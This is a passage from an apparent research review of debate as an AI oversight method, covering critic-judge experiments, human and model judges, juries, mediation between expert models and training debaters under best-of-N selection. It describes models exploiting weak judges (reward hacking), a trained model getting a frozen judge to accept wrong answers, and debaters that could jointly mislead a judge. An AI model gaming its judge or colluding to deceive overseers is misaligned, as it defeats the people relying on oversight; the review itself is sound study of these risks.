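Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the Gemini pair, 15.7 with the Opus pair and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pair on programs, though the larger Qwen pair's gain falls to 7.3 under the simpler judge prompt. Debate had no measurable advantage on programs with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues also count the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss as successes on mathematics, for a total of five successes out of eight.

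The mathematics results look weaker when compared with the answer-only baseline. Debate was 4.9 points better than the answer alone with the larger Qwen pair, about equal with gpt-oss, and 5.0 points worse with the smaller Qwen pair. In all three cases the proposer's speeches had lowered the judge's score, which makes debate look better in the comparison with consultancy. Debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points with the Gemini and Opus pairs, and with the larger Qwen pair on programs. Most of the evidence that a critic gives the judge new information therefore comes from these three results.

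Earlier work also gave a reason to doubt the mathematics results. In May, Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems only a few months old. If a critic finds a real flaw in such a solution, its objection still counts as a mistake according to the label.

### The critic's advantage over the judge

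All five debaters in the May experiments were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks, but as critics they classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This advantage does not fully explain debate's success, because two of the five pairs gained nothing from debate.

The critic's accuracy matters relative to the judge's. As a critic, gpt-oss-120B classified 80% of programs correctly, 12 points above its solve rate. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B, the judge, classified 83% correctly without help, so deferring to the critic would not have improved its accuracy.

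Elasky and colleagues define the critic-judge gap as the difference between the critic's macro-F1 and the answer-only judge's. The table gives this gap in points, calculated from their published counts.

| Pair | Critic's accuracy minus its solve rate | Critic-judge gap | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 16 | 19 | 14.0 |
| Gemini (puzzles) | 28 | 18 | 14.0 |
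| Opus (puzzles) | 18 | 12 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 11 | 1 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss (programs) | 12 | −6 | 1.4 |

These figures support the first explanation more than the paper suggests. The three successful pairs also have the three largest differences between checking and solving, so a threshold of about 14 points would separate them from the others just as well. With so few pairs, even a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successes above the two failures by chance one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues describe the critic-judge gap as a hypothesis.

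Better evidence comes from rerunning the larger Qwen pair's verdicts on programs. The rerun used the same answers and speeches but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that played the debaters, and tried both judge prompts.

| Judge and prompt | Critic-judge gap | Gain from adding the critic's opening to the answer | Full debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 19 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
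| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 11 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 7 | 5.7 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The gain from the critic's opening closely follows the gap. As the judge got stronger, its score without a critic rose from 0.661 to about 0.8, while its score after a debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, so debate helped less. One would expect this if the critic's skill sets the level the judge can reach.

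*Variation in Verification* reports that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, so the critic may have to improve as proposers do to keep catching them.

### Whether the judge checks the criticism

A useful objection can still fail to change the verdict. In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 when its input was 0, but the right output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech, though it got the program's output wrong. The judge drew up a table of test cases and wrote that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, although it could have found the error by reading four lines of code.

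Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model review transcripts for this kind of behaviour. It counted a judge as verifying if the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code, constructing a counterexample or deriving a puzzle's rule from the examples. Restating a debater's claim didn't count. The table shows how often judges verified when their verdict was correct.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Debate |
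|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini (puzzles) | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus (puzzles) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss (programs) | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking once a critic had spoken. No person has verified the reviewing model's labels, and the individual rates on programs have margins of error of 10 to 13 points, but the fall from 67% to 16% is too large to be noise.

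It is less clear that this lack of checking caused the failures. Elasky and colleagues write that these judges failed to use the critic's signal, but by their own measure the critics in both pairs had almost no advantage, so a judge could have checked every objection and still gained little. When the critic's opening appeared, the gpt-oss judge's checking rate fell by 51 points, but its macro-F1 fell by less than two points, a difference that could be chance. Its earlier checks may not have contributed much, or it may have done some checking in reasoning that the transcript didn't record. Separating the two conditions would require a pair with a much better critic and a judge that doesn't check, and none of the five pairs has both.

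A judge can also make mistakes when it checks a program itself. In a debate about the problem "Two Teams", the program was correct and both debaters described it correctly. The Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it anyway because it believed that one line would overwrite the last entry of a list, which the line just above prevented. The judge then traced an example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. Its prompt included an instruction to verify the program independently, which Elasky and colleagues suspect encouraged it to invent a fault. They wrote the simpler prompt after seeing such cases.

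### A task can be much harder than the criticism

Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, but after a debate it correctly judged 92% of the answers, up from 76% when it saw only the answer. The judges that gained nothing from debate had solved 52% and 59% of their own tasks. A judge's solve rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it can use a debate. The judge needs to be able to test an objection, and on these puzzles it can do so by checking the objection against the example grids.

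One Opus debate shows how this can work. The proposer's answer was wrong in 165 cells. In consultancy, it explained that the output consisted of the input, two mirror images and a second copy of the input. Opus 4.5 confirmed that the grid fitted this description and approved it. In the debate, the critic objected that the input shouldn't appear twice, then dropped the point. The judge checked the objection anyway and rejected the answer because the input appears only once in each of the five examples. Counting copies of a grid is easy, even though finding the rule for such a puzzle can be very hard.

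Nearly every time a judge wrongly approved a puzzle answer, it had accepted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the grid followed it. Critics who missed a flaw usually made the same mistake. A critic is most useful when it gives the judge a reason to test the rule itself.

A critic's agreement can also be useful. When Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, it rejected many right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. Adding the critic's opening raised its approval of right answers by 33 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 9. Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate stops judges from approving wrong answers. That is true of this pair when debate is compared with consultancy, but compared with seeing the answer alone, the judge mainly became more willing to approve answers.

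Programs are less favourable for debate than puzzles because false objections are harder to expose, and the critics also raised more of them. A critic that invents a rule for a puzzle has to reconcile it with several examples, but a judge that can't run a program may accept a mistaken trace of it. In one case, the critic left out a counter's update at the end of each loop and concluded that a correct program would print −1.

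*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between types of task when 37 models checked each other's answers on nine benchmarks. Checking brought the largest improvements on sudoku, logic problems and school mathematics, where a reader can often test an answer without solving the problem. The improvements were smaller on questions of fact, where checking takes much the same knowledge as answering. On most tasks, models were also better at checking what they were better at solving. The Gemini result therefore suggests that a judge can supervise work far beyond its own ability on tasks where the objections come down to something it can test.

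### Checking or copying?

If the judge adopted the critic's stance without checking it, debate would still help whenever the critic was the better classifier. Copying would also produce the close match between the critic-judge gap and the gain from debate, so the match doesn't show that judges check what the critic says.

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was lower in debates where the critic was wrong than in those where it was right. Recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 with the larger Qwen pair, from 0.903 to 0.564 with gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 with the smaller Qwen pair. They conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

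The drop in recall is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge would do worse even without them. The conclusion may still be right, but there is no comparison with the judge's recall on those same questions when it sees only the answer.

Another test is to compare the judge's errors with the critic's. On the 120 puzzles, Gemini's critic endorsed ten wrong answers and objected to one right answer. After the debates, the judge approved ten wrong answers and rejected no right ones. With Opus, the critic made 26 errors and the judge 23. With the larger Qwen pair on programs, the critic made about 104 errors and the judge 118, so using the critic's stance as the verdict would have been slightly more accurate.

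These totals show that, on balance, these weaker judges corrected few of the critics' mistakes, so anyone who relied on the verdicts was largely relying on the critics. That is acceptable only if there is some other reason to trust the critics. The totals don't prove that the judges copied. The critics were usually right, so a careful judge would usually agree with them, and their mistakes were mostly missed flaws, which gave the judge no objection to check.

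### Critics and judges from one family

Elasky and colleagues planned cross-family tests, but the tests appear in neither their paper nor the June post. The best available evidence therefore comes from studies of models checking answers without a debate.

Lu and colleagues measured how much more often answers are right when a checking model has accepted them. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models showed signs of such checking in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

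In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after the analysis allowed for how convincing each model's errors were and how lenient each model was. Leniency matters because a model that accepts most answers might accept its own mistakes for that reason alone.

The critics in the debates did better than these results suggest. By Lu and colleagues' measure, a critic's agreement raised the probability that an answer was right by 11 to 26 percentage points, even though the critic was the same model as the proposer. The debate models were newer, and they were prompted to construct difficult cases and work through them. Either factor could explain the difference.

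A critic from another model family might still catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews found, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't test whether a model overlooks mistakes it would naturally make.

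These studies suggest that same-family critics probably miss flaws that a critic from another family would see. They provide less evidence about the judge. A judge from a different family than the critic might be less likely to share the critic's errors, but as a reader of the post pointed out, it might also find the critic's arguments harder to follow.

### What the rebuttals added

Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three successful pairs from May, the two rounds of speeches after the critic's opening changed only one of 120 verdicts with Gemini, seven of 119 with Opus and 36 of 976 with the larger Qwen pair. Macro-F1 didn't change significantly. The smaller Qwen judge changed its verdict more often, switching to approval 104 times and to rejection 28 times, but its overall error rate stayed about the same. With the Gemini models, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared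 with $0.13 for the critic's opening and a verdict, so Elasky and colleagues recommend the shorter format for one-off verdicts. They leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

This agrees with the earlier experiments in which extra rounds made little difference. In the theory, further exchanges help when they narrow a large dispute to something the judge can check. Extra rounds may have added little because many objections in these debates, like the one in "Construct a tree", were already small enough for the judge to check.

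The debaters also used their later speeches badly. One Opus critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated its claim. The critic that had forgotten to update the counter also repeated its claim after the proposer pointed out the omission. The rules didn't let a critic change its stance, which may have discouraged it from admitting a mistake. We can therefore learn little from these results about rebuttals between debaters who can concede or have learned to respond well.

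### Must the critic be an adversary?

Julian Michael, who had earlier compared the set-up to a grader with extra steps, argues that scalable oversight research has to test the adversarial setting, because otherwise it only compares ways of arranging model calls.

Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates were not adversarial. In the prompt, they called the exercise a collaborative review, and the proposer and critic could both win. They say they let the critic agree because this makes the fairest comparison with open consultancy, and that Zachary Kenton suggested it. Kenton's own open debates had forced the opponent to disagree. Elasky and colleagues plan to train models on both their version and one in which only one side can win.

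For training, they propose to reward the winner and penalise the loser when the two disagree. If they agree, neither gets anything when the answer is right, and both lose when it is wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss costs 1 and the judge is always right. A critic that gives an answer probability q of being wrong expects −q from agreeing and

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

from objecting. It does better by objecting whenever q is above one third. If it also earned 1 for correctly agreeing, as the prompt in the experiments implied, the threshold would be one half. So a critic that is free to agree can still have an incentive to look hard for flaws.

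The reply doesn't fully answer Michael, because this calculation assumes a judge who is always right. Sudhir and colleagues note that debaters benefit from honesty only if their opponent can refute a lie convincingly. A judge who copies the critic can't tell a convincing refutation from a bad one. The May and June experiments therefore support using a cooperative critic to help grade answers from current models, but they leave the original claim about opposing debaters mostly untested.

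Running the same questions with a critic that must always object would help with both disputes. The critic's stance would carry no information about whether an answer was right, and a judge who copied it would reject every answer. Any improvement over judging from the answer alone would therefore have to come from the judge's assessment of the arguments.

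## Do people learn more from debates than weaker models do?

Elasky and colleagues used only language models as judges, and some of those judges restated the critic's case instead of testing it. People might make better use of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people and weaker models debates on the same questions. They concluded that the people benefited, while the results for the models were mixed.

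### People and models as judges

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the country funded exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable. Someone who believes nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to choose the false statement.

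Each person judged only one debate.

1. They chose between two general statements about the topic, which showed whether they started with a true or a false general belief. The researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate of three rounds between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had to defend an assigned statement in at most 100 words per round.
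4. They chose between the specific statements again.

In the debate about aircraft, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater wrote "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist" in the same round, without having seen that argument.

The study analysed 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 model judgements. Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer, and four gave up a right one. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant with an assigned position. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

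Debate probably does help people, but by less than the 16 points gained by the group of 92, because that group started with unusually low accuracy. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 324 people, 58 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched from right to wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

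The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was nine points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, the gap could easily be due to chance. There is also little evidence that people learned anything general about the topic. When 89 other people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which is not significantly better than guessing.

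Among the models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044) and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068). Three other strong models showed no significant change.

### How much of the contrast comes from the starting point?

A judge who starts at 41% has many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to lose. For a judge who starts at 85%, the opposite is true. Let a be the judge's accuracy before the debate, c the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects, and l the share of right answers that the judge abandons. Then

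gain = c(1 − a) − l × a,

which is zero when a = c / (c + l). If c and l stay the same, debate helps a judge who starts below this break-even accuracy and harms one who starts above it. The rates below follow from the published figures.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% | 77% |
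| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% | 63% |

People abandoned right answers about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. If people had started at Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 85.3% and still changed their answers at the same rates, they would have lost about four points. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at people's accuracy of 41.3%, it would have gained about six points. The 23-point difference between their results therefore shrinks to ten points or less when both start from the same accuracy, so most of it comes from how much each already knew.

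By this measure, four of the five strong models used the debates better than people did. The measure is rough, since each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct. The rates might also depend on the judge's starting accuracy. A person who knows nothing about a topic is guessing, and a guess is easy to change in either direction, but a strong model's few remaining errors may be harder to correct.

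Even after a debate, people were less accurate than any of these models had been before one. People might have done better if they had seen only which statement Claude Opus 4.5 thought was true, without the arguments, but Carro and colleagues didn't test this. If Opus knows the answers about as well as the other strong models, people who trusted it would have scored far above 57.6%.

### Weaker models

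Three small open models all became less accurate, although they had more room to improve than the strong models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma 3 4B's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The order of the arguments explains much of these losses, which the models' starting accuracy can't account for. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, and Llama and Gemma largely sided with whoever spoke first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs, so its losses need another explanation.

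### Models with an induced false belief

The researchers also tried to match the strong models' starting accuracy to people's by putting either the true or the false general belief into the models' instructions. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. If starting accuracy alone determined whether a judge gains from debate, all five models should then have gained.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Both gains were significant and close to the ten points gained by the 324 people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each changed by less than two points.

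But instructing a model to hold a belief imitates a real belief poorly. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers. When instructed to hold the false belief, it corrected only 6 of 165 wrong answers and abandoned 28 of its 33 right ones. It seems to have followed its assigned role more closely as the debate went on. The instructions told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may conflict.

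Real false beliefs were easier to shift, though not easy. Among people who judged alone and started with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. This fits their results fairly well. Someone who has never heard of a fusion experiment can learn about it from the honest debater, while a strong model has probably read about it already and learns little from the debate. The human result is therefore more like the earlier gains with hidden texts than a gain from following difficult reasoning.

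### Do groups of judges do better?

Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries would be harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. They first sorted 216 people who had judged debates into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

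Voting makes the effect of debate look larger than it is. The individual members gained only 13 points, compared with 19 for the groups. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

The majority's accuracy is lower than a single judge's accuracy, p, when p is below one half and higher when p is above it. When individual accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, majority accuracy rises from 43% to 62%, almost exactly as observed. Voting is still useful after the debate, but it adds about four percentage points to a single judge's accuracy and requires three times as much reading.

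Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In groups of people, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not significant.

People's confidence before the discussion helped predict whether they were right. Among those who had read a debate, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of answers were given with that much confidence.

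Most model juries consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the true belief in their instructions and some with the false one. Voting didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because juries with a well-informed majority were sometimes persuaded to give up the right answer.

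In mixed juries, whose seven judges came from several model families and had different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It slightly lowered accuracy in juries of seven identical judges. Judges in the minority on a mixed jury were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, while those on juries of identical judges were more likely to give up a right one. Since the mixed juries varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

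### Contested claims about COVID-19 and climate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. The comparison condition was assigned consultancy, also with GPT-4o.

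| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group (15.2 points compared with 4.7), but only because consultancy harmed that group and helped the sceptics. The difference between the two leads was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

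After a debate, the judges corrected about 45% of their wrong answers and abandoned about 15% of their right ones. This gives a break-even accuracy of 75%, close to the figure for people in the study by Carro and colleagues, even though the subjects, debaters and judges were different. The similarity suggests that such debates help people whose accuracy would otherwise be below about 75%.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, as Khan and colleagues had found with hidden stories. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

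The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* extends the human study to climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

These results have two familiar weaknesses. The debaters received reference sources to cite, so part of the gain may have come from evidence the judges didn't have. The consultant also had an assigned position. By the published counts, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If they had responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, they would have been more accurate than with debate as long as the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

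Models judged at least as well as people in this study. After a debate, Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, almost the same as the human judges. When GPT-4o played personas based on the human participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, its accuracy was 78.5% if the debaters knew those details and beliefs and 77.3% if they didn't. Rahman and colleagues think such judges are promising for supervising advanced models. But without the judges' accuracy before the debate, we can't tell whether the personas helped them learn from the arguments.

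Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the small models that became less accurate in the study by Carro and colleagues. So weak models can judge some debates successfully. The results may differ because the COVID-19 debaters had real sources to cite, while Claude Opus 4.5 argued from memory.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

Real AI systems are usually right, so people have less reason to doubt them than to doubt an assigned consultant, which is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right.

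Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes on each question looking for evidence online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Experts reviewed the cases where GPT-4 was wrong and thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

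After participants did their own research, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. The research rarely exposed errors. Many participants found material that agreed with some part of the explanation, or found nothing against it, and took this as support. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

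The main experiment didn't include debate, but a preliminary one did, with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have offset some of this drop in accuracy, but people who read them still did no better than the model alone. The arguments were also single statements without replies, so we can't conclude much about longer debates from this result.

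Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On exam questions, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy gives good results while the person and the model can each answer questions the other can't, but it stops working as supervision once the model can answer nearly everything the person can.

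Carro et al. and Rahman et al. avoided this bias by presenting two opposing debaters without indicating which side the AI favoured, but a supervisor will often know or be able to guess what the system has concluded. Recchia et al. know of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a frontier model that chose its own answer.

### Judges that can't use a disagreement

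If weak judges do badly when experts argue, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. Jiang and colleagues based Disagreement Resolution, their alternative to debate, on this idea and used techniques from human mediation.

1. Two expert models answer a question separately, and the procedure continues if they disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
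3. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, then either keeps it or adopts the other's and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives an answer.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts and compared judges of different strengths, ranked by how well they answered each set of questions alone. The weakest judge was 6.3 points more accurate with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, while the two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate. The researchers conclude that a stronger judge can get useful information from a disagreement that only confuses a weaker one.

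The individual results partly support this. On SuperGPQA, GPT-4o mini was slightly better than Gemma 3 4B at answering questions alone. It was also better at judging debates, at 68.3% correct compared with 52.0% for Gemma, which was hardly better than a coin toss. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma did better both alone (20.5% compared with 11.4%) and after a debate (44.3% compared with 34.7%), although both debate scores were worse than a coin toss. But on GPQA, the two were about equally good alone, and GPT-4o mini was still much better at judging debates (63.9% compared with 50.0%). Skill at answering the questions therefore doesn't fully explain which judges can use a debate. The small deficits for the two stronger judges could also be due to chance, because the comparison used only 367 questions.

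Replies seem to have made these judges less accurate. Across both pairs of experts, the judges were right 57.0% of the time when each expert made its case without seeing the other's, and 49.2% after a debate. An expert that must defend a wrong answer can use its replies to explain away good objections, and a judge who can't follow the subject can't tell whether those replies are sound.

Disagreement Resolution avoids this difficulty mostly by having the experts, rather than the judge, settle the answer. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% accuracy therefore mainly measures how often the experts persuaded each other of the right answer. Always accepting the answer of the better expert in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4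 settled on the wrong answer more often than the right one, even though in every exchange one of them had started with the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues call these wrong settlements "agreement traps". They assume that both experts are trying to find the truth, and say that neither their method nor debate would be safe with a fundamentally dishonest model. With Disagreement Resolution, two experts that shared a mistake, or that both wanted to mislead, could give the judge the same answer, and this judge would almost certainly accept it.

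## Do the arguments stay informative when debaters are trained to win?

Debate that doesn't improve a judge's verdicts in a one-off test can still be useful in training, because training changes the answers the judge sees. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with or without a critic. If the proposer starts out right 60% of the time, the judge approves 66% of its answers. Approval rises to 72% if the proposer improves until it is right 70% of the time, but to 78% if it instead learns a way of writing that gets 60% of its wrong answers approved. Training rewards approval, so it favours the new way of writing over better answers. If a critic exposes the errors and so keeps approval of wrong answers at 30%, the proposer can gain only by giving better answers.

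Judge exploitation means winning verdicts by playing on the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right. Many papers call it reward hacking. The critic can do it too, so debate that helps the judge at the start of training may stop helping later.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* follows the 2018 proposal in dropping the debate after training. It compares the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues a case regardless of guilt. The paper accepts that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct and honest answers. It also warns that a model rewarded for fooling its judge may learn to evade its instructions more generally.

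### Training on verdicts without a critic

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly training can go with a judge alone. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The only reward came from a frozen judge, which did not learn during training and had no access to the true answers. The table gives the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems it had not trained on.

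| Judge | Model's accuracy, start → end | Answers the judge accepted, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Some of the accepted errors looked ordinary. In one answer that the strongest judge accepted, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

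Training the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's verdicts had been holding it back. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with true answers, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is weak evidence against that judge. Training under the weakest judge clearly harmed the smaller model, cutting its accuracy to 9%.

Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's lead over the model or on the judge's own quality. Across 12 judge-model combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less severely (a rank correlation of −0.69). In a planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. However, 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as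 the model they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the model.

### Best-of-N as a cheap stand-in for training

Training debaters is expensive, and when it fails, the cause could as easily be badly chosen settings as the debate protocol. Arcadia Alignment therefore uses selection to imitate training. For each question, the procedure builds a tree of answers and criticisms.

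1. The proposer writes 50 answers.
2. For each answer, the critic writes 50 criticisms. It must argue that the answer is wrong and may not concede. In a longer version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each criticism.
3. The judge reads each combination and says whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no".
4. For each answer, the procedure works out the score to expect if the critic draws m criticisms and uses the one that lowers the score most.
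5. The procedure then works out which answer the proposer would submit if it drew n answers and kept the one with the highest score from step 4.
6. Tests or known solutions show how often the submitted answer is right. This is the proposer accuracy, the outcome of the experiment.

Nobody has to draw new samples for each n and m. If N answers are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n selection submits the answer with rank r with probability

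(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer's chance rises from 2% to about 18%. As n and m grow, the proposer comes closer to submitting the answer that survives its most damaging criticism:

max over answers a of [min over criticisms c of J(a, c)],

where J is the judge's score.

An invented example shows how criticism can change the choice.

| | Score with no critic | Scores after three criticisms | Average | Lowest |
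|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right program | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wrong program | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

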